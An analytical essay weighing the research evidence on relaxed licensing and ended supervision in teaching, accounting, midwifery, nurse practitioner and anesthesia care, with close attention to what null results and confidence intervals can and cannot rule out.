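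Massachusetts relaxed its requirements for new teachers more than most states did. Before the pandemic, a new teacher there needed at least a provisional licence, which required a bachelor's degree and passing the state's licensing tests. An initial licence also required a teacher-training programme. In June 2020 the state created an emergency licence that required only the degree. *Teacher Licensure and Workforce Quality* (Chi, Bacher-Hicks and colleagues, 2024) covers 4,680 teachers who were new in their jobs in 2021–22, of whom 1,766 held emergency licences.

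About 18% of the emergency-licensed teachers were rated below proficient, compared with 10% of new teachers with an initial licence. This was partly because emergency-licensed teachers more often worked in schools with many low-income pupils. Within the same school, they were 5.7 percentage points more likely to be rated below proficient than teachers with initial licences. Provisional licence holders, who had passed the tests but not necessarily completed the training, were 4.1 points more likely. The difference between the two groups could easily be chance, so the tests made no detectable difference to ratings, while full training may have made some.

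Massachusetts measures pupils' progress by ranking each child from 1 to 99 against children with similar earlier test scores. Chi and colleagues averaged these ranks for each teacher and adjusted for the kinds of pupils in the class. Pupils of emergency-licensed teachers ranked 0.2 points lower in maths and 1.2 points lower in English than pupils of new teachers with initial licences. Neither difference was statistically significant. Ranks were available only for grades 4 to 8, so the samples were much smaller than for the ratings, with 205 emergency-licensed teachers in maths and 188 in English.

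The results were worse for emergency-licensed teachers with no earlier tie to teaching, meaning those who had not recently worked in the state's public schools, enrolled in a training programme or attempted a licensing test. Nearly a quarter were rated "needs improvement". Their pupils ranked 5.1 points lower in English than pupils of teachers with initial licences, a statistically significant difference, though it is based on only 36 teachers. The gap in maths was 2.8 points and could have been due to chance.

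These 36 people are the closest the study has to marginal entrants. Many of the others had already been trying to become teachers and might have qualified within a year or two without the waiver. Chi and colleagues suggest that these people were "waiting in the wings" and warn that a permanent change could attract a different group.

Later results from Massachusetts fit that warning. Ben Backes, James Cowan, Dan Goldhaber and Roddy Theobald studied several cohorts of emergency-licensed teachers. According to a summary by the National Council on Teacher Quality (NCTQ), these teachers' pupils scored significantly lower in maths and science, though not in reading, than other pupils in the same school and year. The later entrants accounted for most of the gap. In elementary maths, their pupils fell behind by roughly the difference between having a first-year teacher and having one in the fifth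 or sixth year. Pupils also did somewhat worse on a combined measure of absences, discipline, grades and progress to the next year.

The entrants had changed, although the formal requirement was a bachelor's degree throughout. Among the earliest applicants, 60% had already passed their first licensing tests and a quarter had enrolled in a training programme. In later cohorts, only about half as many had any such history. An evaluation of the first entrants therefore overstated how well the rule would work once more people had heard of it.

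Other states also relaxed their rules. New Jersey let people defer the licensing tests for a year if they had enrolled in or completed a training programme and had 50 hours of classroom experience. Backes and Goldhaber found that these teachers' pupils made at least as much progress as those of other new teachers. Principals rated the teachers lower, but Chi and colleagues note that the schools and classes they taught in largely explained the gap. Michigan's waiver was narrower still, covering people who had finished a traditional training programme but could not take the tests. Guzman, Kilbride and colleagues (2025), in *Michigan Teacher Licensure, Retention, and Effectiveness During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, found that these teachers had similar ratings to other teachers and stayed in their jobs at similar rates. Beach and colleagues contrast these temporary waivers with Texas, where schools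 now employ many teachers who hold no state licence and need not obtain one.

| State | What a new teacher still needed | Results compared with other teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Completed training programme; tests within a year | Similar ratings and retention |
| New Jersey | Enrolment in training and 50 hours' experience; tests within a year | Similar or better pupil progress; lower ratings |
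| Massachusetts, early entrants | Bachelor's degree, though most had an earlier tie to teaching | Similar pupil progress; lower ratings than fully trained teachers |
| Massachusetts, later entrants | Bachelor's degree, and fewer had an earlier tie | Lower maths and science scores; no difference in reading |
| Texas, uncertified teachers | No state teaching licence | One to six months' less learning, depending on grade |

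States that relaxed their rules more, and for longer, tended to have worse results. This suggests that the relaxed rules contributed, but the states also differed in their schools and tests, and researchers used different methods to study them.

Some commentators concluded from the early results that teachers do not need traditional preparation. The Learning Policy Institute's *What Kind of Emergency Hires Do Well at Teaching?* (2024) argues the opposite from the same studies. It points out that more than two-thirds of the Massachusetts emergency hires had some preparation or school experience, and that those with neither did worst. It also stresses that the New Jersey evidence on test scores is weak. Only 58 temporarily licensed teachers had usable results, and because the state had suspended testing, researchers had to measure progress over three years, during which each pupil had other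 teachers too. New Jersey's temporary licence holders were also less likely to stay, with about 73% still teaching in the state after a year, compared with 88% of fully prepared beginners.

The early studies did not test what happens when untrained people teach, as the institute rightly says, but they also did not show that training made the difference. Chi and colleagues counted people as having an earlier tie if they had attempted a licensing test, even if they failed it, or had held any staff job in a public school. That category captures interest in teaching at least as much as preparation for it. People who try for years to become teachers may work harder at the job than people who try it because entry has become easier. Chi and colleagues conclude only that states should be flexible towards people who have already shown a commitment to teaching.

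Neither side can say who would otherwise have taught these pupils. Emergency-licensed teachers worked disproportionately in schools that struggle to recruit, so without them pupils might have had a series of substitutes or a much larger class rather than a fully trained teacher.

### Accountants, midwives and health workers

A useful requirement can also be set too high. American states gradually raised the education required for an accounting licence from the usual 120 college credit hours to 150, in effect adding a fifth year. Barrios (2022) compared accountants licensed before and after the change. Fewer people entered the profession under the new rule, which deterred strong candidates as well as weak ones. Those who did enter were no better on observable measures, such as their later careers.

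Early midwife licensing had a very different result. Between 1900 and 1940, many states and cities began to require licences of midwives, who often had no formal training. Anderson and colleagues (2020) compared places that introduced the requirement at different times and found that it reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7%. An effect that is small in percentage terms can still matter a great deal. Unlike the accountants' rule, which added a year to an education that already ended in a demanding exam, the midwives' rule was often the first check of any kind on people doing dangerous work, which may be why it saved lives.

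The Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against licensing, compiled one table of studies on licensing and quality. The table may describe each study accurately, but that would not by itself make the number of studies on each side a neutral tally. Many of the studies concern requirements added on top of others, where one would expect a small effect.

Recent changes in health care are more relevant to safety, but the research on them is no more informative about it. Until the end of 2022, American clinicians needed a special federal waiver to prescribe buprenorphine for opioid addiction, and many had to complete extra training to get it. Congress then abolished the requirement. Researchers have mostly examined whether more clinicians prescribed the drug and more patients received it. These are sensible measures, since untreated addiction is often fatal, but they do not show whether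 newly eligible prescribers made more mistakes.

During the pandemic, states gave health workers emergency licences, many of which let clinicians licensed in one state treat patients in another. Studies have mostly counted these clinicians and the patients they reached. Even a careful safety study would provide little evidence about unqualified entrants, because most of the people involved had already met the full requirements elsewhere.

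### How much harm a null result could hide

When researchers report no significant difference, they mean that chance alone could have produced the gap they saw. The true gap may not be zero. A 95% confidence interval shows which values remain plausible, and for most of these estimates it is

estimate ± 1.96 × standard error.

In Massachusetts, for example, the estimated effect on maths was −0.18 points with a standard error of 1.10, so the interval runs from about −2.3 to +2.0. The table gives the same calculation for the other results on pupils' progress, and an approximate one from Markovic's counts of disciplinary cases.

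| Comparison | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, all emergency-licensed teachers | −0.2 points | −2.3 to +2.0 |
| English, all emergency-licensed teachers | −1.2 points | −3.2 to +0.7 |
| Maths, no earlier tie to teaching | −2.8 points | −6.2 to +0.6 |
| English, no earlier tie to teaching | −5.1 points | −8.6 to −1.7 |
| Wisconsin discipline, diploma privilege against exam | 4% lower | 18% lower to 13% higher |
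| The same, without lawyers now practising elsewhere | 5% higher | 12% lower to 26% higher |

The first row is a fairly informative null result because it makes a large average loss in maths unlikely. The third row is also not statistically significant, but it is compatible with a loss nearly three times as large, so it is not evidence that untrained entrants teach maths just as well.

The Wisconsin intervals are too wide to settle the main question about lawyers. Rozema's 25-year figures imply that lawyers without the exam received about 31% more sanctions. That is just outside the Wisconsin ranges, but the true ranges are somewhat wider, because the calculation treats every case as independent and 17% of the cases involved repeat offenders. Rozema's own estimate is also uncertain. He puts the exam's effect at 0.9% a year, which matches a fall of about 24% spread evenly over 25 years, and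 the upper end of his interval at 1.6% a year. On the same reading, the exam and the rules that came with it could have reduced sanctions by as much as 40%. His ten-year range is even less conclusive. The rate was between 0.8% and 2.0% for lawyers who passed, against 1.7% for the rest, so the exam could have halved early sanctions or increased them by nearly a fifth.

No such range is available for the Uber comparisons. The early draft calculates standard errors by grouping drivers according to where they were based, and the New Jersey analysis appears to have had only two groups, far too few for the method to work. With more than a million trips, chance differences between journeys add little uncertainty anyway. The greater uncertainty is whether the drivers differed for reasons unrelated to the licence, which a confidence interval does not account for.

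In the English results, the average obscured a problem in a small group. The 36 teachers with no earlier tie made up 19% of the emergency-licensed teachers in that sample. Their 5.1-point shortfall lowered the overall average by about 1.0 point, out of a total gap of 1.2 points. The other four-fifths were almost level with fully trained beginners.

Anderson and colleagues found an effect of about 7% for midwives. Few people would call it trivial if ending a requirement raised serious harm by that much, yet a 7% difference would fall well within either of the Wisconsin intervals. Detecting it reliably would take roughly 7,000 disciplinary cases, about eleven times as many as Wisconsin recorded in 15 years.

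## State laws that ended physician supervision

When a state gives nurse practitioners full practice authority, it removes only the required physician's check. The same people keep treating patients, with the same training, so these reforms are a closer parallel to dropping human review of AI than abolishing a bar exam or a teaching licence would be. Milbank Memorial Fund's *Investing in Primary Care* (2025) counts 28 states and Washington, DC, with full practice authority. The Department of Veterans Affairs gave its own nurse practitioners this authority nationwide in 2016. Because states changed their laws in different years, economists can run difference-in-differences studies, and most of these have found no measurable harm. How much these findings reveal about supervision depends on how much the physicians had been checking.

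### What supervision meant in practice

Some states required a physician to review charts or be on site, while others required a written protocol listing the conditions the nurse practitioner could treat (Ahn, 2025, *The Impact of Nurse Practitioner Autonomy on Patient Sorting and Health Outcomes*). In South Carolina, a nurse practitioner needed a written agreement with a physician to prescribe. *Just What the Nurse Practitioner Ordered* (Alexander and Schnell, 2017) reports anecdotal evidence that nurse practitioners often had trouble finding or affording a willing physician. Some had to move or stop practising when their physician retired, moved away or died.

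A nurse practitioner who pays a physician in another town for a signature may get little checking in return. The physician then catches almost no errors, and ending the agreement saves the fee but changes few clinical decisions. A physician in the same clinic who discusses difficult cases may catch many more errors, but the clinic can keep that arrangement after the law stops requiring it. Timothy Smith (2026), in *With expanded scope, where do NPs practice?*, cites an AMA brief in which 95% of nurse practitioners reported working on a physician-led team. Repeal may therefore mostly end the least useful supervision. If so, studies of repeal understate what close supervision contributes.

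Of the 24 states where Alexander and Schnell found independent prescribing, eight still required beginners to work under supervision or collaboration for an initial period, such as 1,000 hours in Colorado or two years in Maine. Researchers generally counted these states as having ended supervision. They classified states by their statutory requirements and did not observe how often supervisors read charts or changed decisions.

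### Malpractice payouts and disciplinary action

In *Nurse Practitioner Scope of Practice and Patient Harm*, Markowitz and Smith (2023) used a federal database of malpractice payments and disciplinary actions to look for harm to patients. They compared 20 states that ended supervision between 1998 and 2019 with states that kept it. Because malpractice payments involving nurse practitioners are rare, they used a method that compares proportional changes. If payments fell by 10% in the reforming states and by 5% elsewhere, the estimated effect would be a fall of about 5% (0.90 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.95).

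Payouts against nurse practitioners fell by an estimated 16% to 22%, depending on the model, but this was not statistically significant. Payouts did not rise significantly for any type of injury, from emotional harm to death. Disciplinary actions for unsafe care, which the data cover from 2010, rose by a statistically insignificant 6%, or 0.04 cases per state per year. Markowitz and Smith repeated the analysis for registered nurses, whom the laws do not affect, and found no change there either. Regulatory violations by nurse practitioners, a broad category that includes poor record-keeping and working outside the permitted scope, did rise by 56%, but the increase was only marginally significant and largely disappeared when they traced the effect year by year.

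The reforms changed little else that could have affected the result. Most states had already let nurse practitioners prescribe controlled drugs under supervision, so the new laws mainly removed that supervision. However, nurses who had worked under strict protocols may also have gained some new tasks.

The estimates are imprecise, however, because states averaged only about 3 payouts a year against nurse practitioners, compared with 181 against physicians. In 30% of cases, a state had no payouts against nurse practitioners in a given year. The margin of error is so wide that a 28% rise, like the 22% fall, would not have been statistically significant. A rise that large is unlikely because the estimates show a fall, but a modest rise is still possible.

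Payouts also take time to appear. A payment is typically reported four years after the mistake, so some payouts for mistakes made near the end of the period were still missing. Markowitz and Smith got similar results when they left out the final year. Among people who make a claim, payouts track error fairly well. In an audit that Markowitz and Smith cite, 73% of claimants whose injuries were due to error received compensation, and 72% of those whose injuries were not due to error received none. But the audit could not cover people who never made a claim, and payouts miss any harm that a patient never noticed or never pursued.

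Physicians' payouts fell by a statistically significant 21% to 24%. *The Extraregulatory Effect of Nurse Practitioner Scope-of-Practice Laws on Physician Malpractice Rates* (McMichael et al., 2017) had earlier found a fall of as much as 31%. An obvious explanation is that a supervising physician can be liable for a nurse practitioner's mistake without having met the patient, and that liability ends with the supervision agreement unless the physician also employs the nurse.

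The size of the fall does not fit this explanation well. Payouts against physicians fell by 36 to 41 per state per year, more than ten times the average number against nurse practitioners. If physicians had been paying for that many nurse practitioners' mistakes, claims should have shifted to the nurse practitioners and payouts against them should have risen steeply. Markowitz and Smith suggest that physicians may also have changed how they practised or which patients they saw. Something else may have changed in the reforming states at about the same time, although the two groups of states did not diverge significantly before the reforms. If something else did change, the result for nurse practitioners is less secure too.

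### Access to care and patients' health

Alexander and Schnell studied 18 states that let nurse practitioners prescribe without a physician's involvement at some point between 1990 and 2014. After the change, residents reported 0.17 fewer days of poor mental health per month, about 5% of the average. Deaths related to mental health, which included suicides, overdoses and some accidents, also appeared to fall, but the overall estimate was imprecise. In counties with few psychiatrists, these deaths fell by an additional 11% of their average, and suicides by an additional 7%. This suggests that the laws helped mainly by getting treatment to people who would otherwise have gone without it.

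Opioid prescriptions also rose, which could have caused harm that the mental-health survey would not detect. But the death counts, which included overdoses, did not rise. Markowitz and Smith also cite a later study by McMichael in which nurse practitioners prescribed more opioids after gaining independence while physicians prescribed fewer, so the total fell.

Traczynski and Udalova (2018), in *Nurse practitioner independence, health care utilization, and health outcomes*, found that patients had more frequent routine checkups and received better care when states let nurse practitioners work without physician supervision. Emergency visits fell for conditions that good primary care can usually control. Traczynski and Udalova attribute the gains partly to lower administrative costs, which fits the idea that some supervision agreements take time and money without improving treatment.

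Ahn's results are less favourable. Using a national household survey from 2010 to 2019, she compared 14 states that ended supervision with states in the same region that kept it. Patients who already had three or more chronic conditions made 0.29 more visits a year to nurse practitioners, a rise of 46%, and barely reduced their visits to physicians. Healthier people did not significantly change whom they saw.

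Measured health did not improve as visits increased. Self-rated physical health fell by about 0.6 points on a 100-point scale, too little to matter clinically. Emergency visits rose by 0.01 to 0.02 per person per year, compared with an average of about 0.2, and hospital admissions did not clearly change. Diagnoses of several chronic diseases increased, which may explain part of the decline in self-rated health. People who learn they have diabetes, for example, may rate their health lower even if they are better off knowing. Ahn could not rule out overdiagnosis or poorer treatment, partly because the survey follows each person for only two years.

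Ahn also tested whether nurse practitioners prescribed antibiotics more often for viral infections, which the drugs do not treat. She estimated a rise of 20.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −7 to +48. She reports no significant change, but the interval is wide enough that prescribing could have become much worse or slightly better.

Her estimates for diagnoses vary widely between versions of the analysis. In the 2025 draft, diagnoses of high blood pressure among people with few existing conditions rose by about 0.5 percentage points, but in her later summary, *Who Benefits When Nurse Practitioners Gain Independence?* (2026), they rose by 3.4 points. The 46% rise in visits is a firmer result because it is the same in both. It also matters for the malpractice study, because if sicker patients moved to nurse practitioners, payouts against nurse practitioners could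 have risen even with equally good care. That makes the absence of a detectable rise somewhat more reassuring.

### Nurse anesthetists and Medicare's opt-out

Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older Americans, long paid for anesthesia given by a nurse anesthetist only if a physician supervised. Since November 2001, governors have been able to opt their states out by writing to the federal agency that runs the program. Twenty-two states had done so by 2024, according to *Modelling the economic constraints and consequences of anaesthesia associate expansion*, a British review.

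Dulisse and Cromwell (2010), in *No Harm Found When Nurse Anesthetists Work Without Supervision By Physicians*, examined 481,440 Medicare hospital stays from 1999 to 2005, by which time 14 states had opted out of the supervision rule. The table compares the odds of death or a complication in those states with the odds for patients of anesthesiologists working alone in states that kept the rule, which are set at 1.

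| Who gave the anesthesia | Death, before opt-out | Death, after | Complication, before | Complication, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse anesthetist alone | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Anesthesiologist alone | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Both as a team | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

None of the changes in deaths was statistically significant. Dulisse and Cromwell concluded that opting out had not endangered patients and recommended ending the requirement in every state.

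Dulisse and Cromwell's own figures do not support so broad a recommendation. Between 1999 and 2005, the share of operations in which a nurse anesthetist worked without an anesthesiologist rose from 17.6% to 22.5% in the opt-out states and from 7.0% to 12.0% in the states that kept the rule. Both increases were about five percentage points, so opting out seems to have had little effect on who gave the anesthesia. The rule had also required little, because the operating surgeon could serve as the supervisor, and Dulisse and Cromwell note that surgeons now largely defer to anesthetists. Since surgeons barely supervised under the rule, the results of removing it cannot show what an attentive supervisor would have caught.

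The study could also have missed a substantial increase in deaths. Its sample includes roughly 6,000 patients whom nurse anesthetists treated alone after an opt-out, of whom about 130 died. A rough calculation from those numbers puts the change in the odds of death somewhere between a 15% decrease and a 30% increase. The study also counted deaths from any cause, most of which had nothing to do with anesthesia. If anesthetic mistakes caused one death in 50, doubling the number of deaths from those mistakes would raise total deaths by only 2%.

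The American Society of Anesthesiologists, which represents physicians, raised different objections in its *Summary of research studies comparing anesthesia professionals* (2016). It notes that the nurse anesthetists' association paid for the study and argues that the study adjusted too little for how sick the patients were. It also disputes the use of a billing code to identify nurses working alone. Miller and colleagues found that 47.5% of the 538 hospitals that billed only under this code had affiliated anesthesiologists. If anesthesiologists took part in some cases billed as solo, the study would understate any difference between the two professions. This error would matter less in a comparison of the same states before and after an opt-out, if hospitals' billing habits stayed the same.

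The society prefers a study of Pennsylvania patients by Silber and colleagues, who found 2.5 more deaths per 1,000 cases when no anesthesiologist directed the care. But that study compared groups of patients and did not test a change in the law, so unmeasured differences between the groups could explain part of the gap. A 2014 review by the Cochrane Collaboration, which assesses medical evidence, concluded that nobody could say definitively which kind of anesthesia care was better.

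A larger study by Negrusa and colleagues examined 5.7 million anesthesia cases. The odds of a complication did not differ with a state's scope-of-practice rules or with who provided the care, according to *Effect of practice restriction, physician supervision on anesthesia patient safety* (Mathias, 2016). The nurse anesthetists' association, AANA, cites both this study and the one it funded in its case for independent practice.

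Most governors who opted out said they wanted to improve access to anesthesia. Medical Xpress (2017) reported that *Assessing the impact of state "opt-out" policy on access to and costs* (Schneider et al., 2017) found no evidence that opting out improved access. If the reform changed little in the operating theatre, it is unsurprising that it had no detectable benefit or harm.

### Physician assistants in New Hampshire

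Physician assistants diagnose and treat patients, traditionally under an agreement with a physician. A New Hampshire law, House Bill 1222, lets those with more than 8,000 hours of clinical practice request a waiver of that agreement, and from 2027 they will not need the agreement. The law also set up a committee of legislators, which found "no decline in safety or quality of care" in states that had relaxed or abolished such agreements, according to *Removing PA supervision does not affect patient care, report finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

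This finding is weaker evidence than the law-change studies. The committee reported that it had received no information showing more harm, which is different from measuring harm and finding none. It did receive a 2023 study that found no rise in malpractice cases where states had relaxed the agreements. This was probably *Medical Malpractice Payment Reports of Physician Assistants/Associates Related to State Practice Laws*, which compared states with permissive and restrictive laws from 2010 to 2019. Payouts are an imperfect measure of harm, and permissive states may differ from restrictive ones in other ways.

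### How better access can hide worse care

A study of a law change usually measures the total effect on a state's population, including people who had no clinician before. Suppose 600 of 1,000 sick people get treatment under supervision. Mistakes seriously harm 2% of them, and illness seriously harms 8% of the 400 who go untreated, for a total of 12 + 32 = 44 people. After the state ends supervision, 800 people get treatment, but mistakes seriously harm 3% of them. The total falls to 24 + 16 = 40, so the population is better off even though treatment is 50% more likely to cause serious harm. If the reform had brought no new patients into care, the total would have risen to 50.

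The gains that Alexander and Schnell found in places with few psychiatrists could therefore have come with somewhat worse care per visit. This is plausible because Chan and Chen (2022), in *The Productivity of Professions*, found that emergency patients had more preventable hospital admissions when they saw a nurse practitioner instead of a physician.

A few studies avoid the problem by examining nurse practitioners' own patients. Markowitz and Smith cite a study of community health centres where state supervision rules made no difference to how often nurse practitioners counselled smokers, treated depression or prescribed statins for high cholesterol. In another study, ending supervision did not lead nurse practitioners to prescribe more inappropriate antibiotics or order more unnecessary scans. These results suggest routine care did not deteriorate. They are weaker evidence about rare missed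 diagnoses that a supervisor might have caught, so Markowitz and Smith studied malpractice.

### When states reform and what they enforce

If states change their laws when care is already improving, researchers could credit the laws with the improvement and miss some harm. Ahn found that some characteristics predicted whether a state would reform, but no economic or health measure she tested predicted when. She attributes the timing largely to politics, since reforms often follow a decade of lobbying. Alexander and Schnell also found no link between the timing and insurance coverage, unemployment or the supply of clinicians. These checks make the studies more credible, but something unmeasured could still have affected both the timing of the reforms and the quality of care.

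Unsupervised practice in Florida often goes beyond what the statute allows. Since 2020, the state has let nurse practitioners with at least 3,000 recent clinical hours work without supervision, but only in primary care. Timothy Smith reports for the AMA that Rebekah Bernard and colleagues telephoned a random sample of these nurse practitioners' practices and reached 328. They found that 194, or 59%, did clinical work outside primary care, including 53 in cosmetic and similar practices, 53 in psychiatry or addiction medicine and nine in cardiology.

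The callers asked whether the practice offered primary care to someone "seeking a doctor". That wording could have produced a few misleading answers, but probably not enough to explain the result. The state evidently did little to enforce the limit, so a researcher who relied on the statute would wrongly treat Florida as a test of unsupervised primary care. Loose enforcement before a reform would cause the opposite error, because some nurses counted as supervised under the law would already have been working alone.

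### The physicians' and the nurses' readings

The AMA argues that nurse practitioners' shorter training makes independent practice dangerous, and it campaigns against what it calls "scope creep". Bernard, a family physician who has written two books on the subject, told the AMA that she had found no studies showing what care looks like without physicians on the team. She has a point, because the law-change studies do not isolate the effect of close teamwork. But the AMA's position implies that harm should rise when states drop the requirement, and researchers have found no such rise in payouts or disciplinary records. The AMA's members also have a financial interest in the outcome, since supervision can bring them fees and limits competition.

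The American Association of Nurse Practitioners (2026) cites a review of 117 systematic reviews, covering 1,653 studies, to argue that nurse practitioners' care is as good as physicians' or better. Its members gain income and autonomy from full practice authority. Much of the research it lists compares the two professions without testing what happens when supervision is removed. A nurse practitioner who gets good results with a physician available for advice may not get them without one.

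Markowitz and Smith's own wording also varies. Their paper reports no evidence of harm severe enough to lead to payouts or disciplinary action. In a summary for the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours less regulation, they write that their results "suggest that there is no harm". With about three payouts per state per year, the data support only the paper's narrower wording.

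## Comparisons of patients assigned to different professions

Researchers can separate the quality of care from access to it by comparing patients who came to the same clinic but saw different professionals. But sicker patients tend to end up with physicians. Morgan, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Factors Associated With Having a Physician, Nurse Practitioner, or Physician Assistant*, examined the records of 374,223 veterans with diabetes and found that physicians' patients were modestly more complex than those of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. A fair comparison therefore requires nearly random assignment of patients to professionals.

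### Emergency departments for veterans

Chan and Chen got that element of chance from staff rosters. Their study, revised in December 2025 and since published in the *American Economic Review*, covers 1.1 million daytime visits to 44 emergency departments run by the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) between January 2017 and January 2020, just after the VA gave its nurse practitioners full practice authority. Each patient saw one of 156 nurse practitioners or one of 1,348 physicians.

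The instrument is the number of nurse practitioners on duty that day. Managers usually set rosters months ahead and cannot know who will fall ill, so patients who arrive when two nurse practitioners are working should be much like those who arrive when none is. There were no nurse practitioners on duty on 38% of days, one on 47%, and two or more on the rest. Each additional nurse practitioner raised a patient's chance of seeing one by 18.6 percentage points. Chan and Chen compared patients within the same department and adjusted for the year, month, day of the week and hour, partly because nurse practitioners work fewer weekends.

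Their main measure of quality is preventable hospitalization, a hospital stay within 30 days for a condition that timely treatment can usually control, such as asthma or diabetes. The results imply that each additional nurse practitioner on duty raised the rate among all patients by about 0.047 percentage points. That would mean seeing a nurse practitioner raised the rate by about 0.25 points (0.047 ÷ 0.186), or 20% of the average rate.

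The table sets simple averages for each profession's patients beside the estimates from the instrument.

| Outcome | Physicians' patients | Nurse practitioners' patients | Estimated effect of seeing a nurse practitioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of stay | 175 minutes | 120 minutes | 11% longer |
| Cost of the visit | $978 | $813 | 7% higher |
| Preventable hospitalization | 1.4% | 0.8% | 20% higher |

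The simple averages favour nurse practitioners on all three rows, but the estimates using the instrument favour physicians. Nurse practitioners' patients were about two years younger, had fewer chronic illnesses and had spent less time in hospital the year before. Adjustment removed only part of this advantage. Before Chan and Chen adjusted the figures, nurse practitioners' visits cost 30% less than physicians'. After they adjusted for age, illnesses, vital signs, diagnosis and earlier use of care, the visits still cost 10% less. Using the instrument, they estimated that the visits actually cost 7% more.

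Any study that relies on adjustment alone could have the same problem. Easier cases could also explain why nurse anesthetists' patients had lower odds of death than anesthesiologists' patients in Dulisse and Cromwell's study.

The instrument would be invalid if the number of nurse practitioners on duty affected patients in some other way, such as by slowing down physicians with requests for help. Chan and Chen tested for this among patients who arrived between 5 and 8 a.m., too early to see a nurse practitioner but often still in the department when the nurse practitioners' shifts began. These patients fared no differently on days when nurse practitioners came in. Patients' characteristics also did not vary with the number on duty, and the estimates changed little under any of 256 combinations of adjustments.

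Chan and Chen found no statistically significant difference in deaths within 30 days. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of seeing a nurse practitioner runs from 0.34 percentage points fewer deaths to 0.11 points more. About 1.2% of all patients died within 30 days, so nurse practitioners could have lowered the death rate by more than a quarter or raised it by about 9%. Even with more than a million visits, the study could not rule out an increase as large as the 7% difference that midwife licensing made to mothers' deaths.

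### Easy cases and hard cases

Nurse practitioners also made different decisions from physicians. They asked for a specialist's opinion 11% more often, ordered 8% more CT scans and 7% more X-rays, and prescribed opioids 20% less often. Among patients with common infections, they prescribed antibiotics 6% more often, yet more of their patients came back with an infection. Chan and Chen interpret these decisions as a sensible response to being less sure of a diagnosis. Someone who cannot tell which patients need a drug will prescribe it less if giving it wrongly is the worse mistake, as with opioids, and more if withholding it wrongly is worse, as with antibiotics.

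The extra use of resources grew with the difficulty of the case. Chan and Chen divided patients into four equal groups by their number of chronic illnesses. Seeing a nurse practitioner raised the cost of the visit by 7% in the second-lowest group and by 12% in the highest, where it also raised the length of stay by 28%. For the 5% of patients with the deadliest diagnoses, seeing a nurse practitioner roughly doubled the length of stay, raised costs by 25% and increased the chance of admission to hospital by 26 percentage points.

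Estimates for single diagnoses are too rough to use. The one for heart attacks implies that seeing a nurse practitioner raised the admission rate by 123 percentage points, which is impossible.

Preventable hospitalizations followed the opposite pattern. They were significantly more common among nurse practitioners' patients in the simpler groups, but not in the most complex group. Among the 5% of patients with the deadliest diagnoses, the rate was three percentage points lower for those treated by nurse practitioners. Nurse practitioners probably recognised the dangerous cases and admitted those patients at once, which cost more but protected them, while patients who looked well enough to go home got less of this extra caution.

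The simplest cases were not the ones in which patients were safest from a preventable hospital stay, which complicates a common proposal. According to the evidence brief *The Quality of Care Provided by Advanced Practice Nurses*, physicians' groups that support supervision envisage physicians delegating less complex patients to supervised nurse practitioners. Delegating simple cases would cost less than delegating average ones. Chan and Chen estimate that giving nurse practitioners a quarter of all the department's emergency cases would cost $129 million a year after counting their lower wages, but only $29 million if they took the simplest quarter. The extra spending on care behind the first figure is uncertain, with a confidence interval that just includes zero.

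The difference in length of stay was roughly half as large among clinicians who had seen about 108 more patients with the same diagnosis. The difference in preventable hospitalizations did not shrink, so experience alone may not remove it.

### What the study leaves open about supervision

Chan and Chen compared physicians with unsupervised nurse practitioners. They did not compare the same nurse practitioners with and without supervision, so the study cannot show what supervision had been preventing. Suppose 12.0 of every 1,000 patients who see a physician have a preventable hospital stay, and 14.5 of every 1,000 who see an unsupervised nurse practitioner do. Under supervision, the nurse practitioners' figure might also have been 14.5 if supervisors rarely changed anything, or 12.0 if they caught every mistake that a physician would not have made. It might also have been 11.0, because two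 people may notice more than either would alone. Ending supervision would have caused no extra hospital stays per 1,000 patients in the first case, 2.5 in the second and 3.5 in the third, and the study is compatible with all three.

The comparison is closer to a test of changing who makes decisions than of removing the person who checks them. The nurse practitioners also weren't on their own, since the departments must have at least one physician on duty at all times. However, Chan and Chen found no sign that nurse practitioners' patients did better when the physicians on duty were better.

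The AMA nevertheless cited an early version of the study to support physician-led care. David Chan, a physician and economist, was more careful when he spoke to Timothy Smith in *Author of landmark study on NPs in ED*. He said the questions that still need research include whether supervision, collaboration, further training or decision support can narrow the gap.

Nursing organisations rejected the findings when the first version appeared (Brooks, 2023, *Organizations Take Issue with Data Regarding Nurse Practitioner Care in the ED*). They objected that the paper had not been peer-reviewed, which it now has been, and that it covered a single work setting. It covers one health system but 44 emergency departments. They also objected that the unadjusted data did not support the conclusions. Those data do favour nurse practitioners, but mainly because they had healthier patients.

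Their objection to the sample is stronger, since 156 nurse practitioners is a small number for judging a profession. Chan and Chen found similar results when they extended the analysis to 110 departments with 491 nurse practitioners. But veterans are mostly older men, and emergency nurse practitioners at Veterans Affairs are older on average than those elsewhere, so the size of the gap could differ in other hospitals.

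### Primary care for veterans

In another comparison from the same health system, nurse practitioners did at least as well as physicians. *Doing More with Less* (Currie and Zhang, 2025) relies on how the Department of Veterans Affairs assigns new patients to primary care providers. The patient names a preferred clinic and date, and the clinic books whoever has room. The 2022 manuscript covers 802,777 men who enrolled between January 2005 and February 2017, and 7,548 providers at 725 clinics. About three-quarters of the providers were physicians. The rest were nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whom the study combines.

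Currie and Zhang scored each provider by how often patients went to hospital over the next three years, with separate scores for mental health, heart and circulatory disease, and conditions that good primary care can usually control. Physicians scored about 0.1 standard deviations worse than the other providers for heart and circulatory disease, and slightly less than 0.1 worse for conditions that primary care can usually control. Only the difference for heart and circulatory disease was statistically significant. There was no difference for mental health.

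These results make it unlikely that nurse practitioners do much worse in this setting. About 2.5% of patients had a preventable hospital stay within three years, so a 20% gap, like the one in emergency departments, would be 0.5 percentage points. A rough conversion of Currie and Zhang's estimate puts the true difference between 0.19 points in favour of the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 0.02 points against them. This range is too narrow because their method pulls each provider's score towards the average, but a realistic correction would not widen it enough to include a gap of 0.5 points against them.

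But comparing professions was only a small part of their study, and they are cautious about it. The nurse practitioners clinics choose to lead a primary care team may be better than most. Patients may also have been assigned less randomly between professions than within them. Physicians' patients were slightly older and were more often diagnosed with circulatory disease after the first visit, which might account for the one significant difference.

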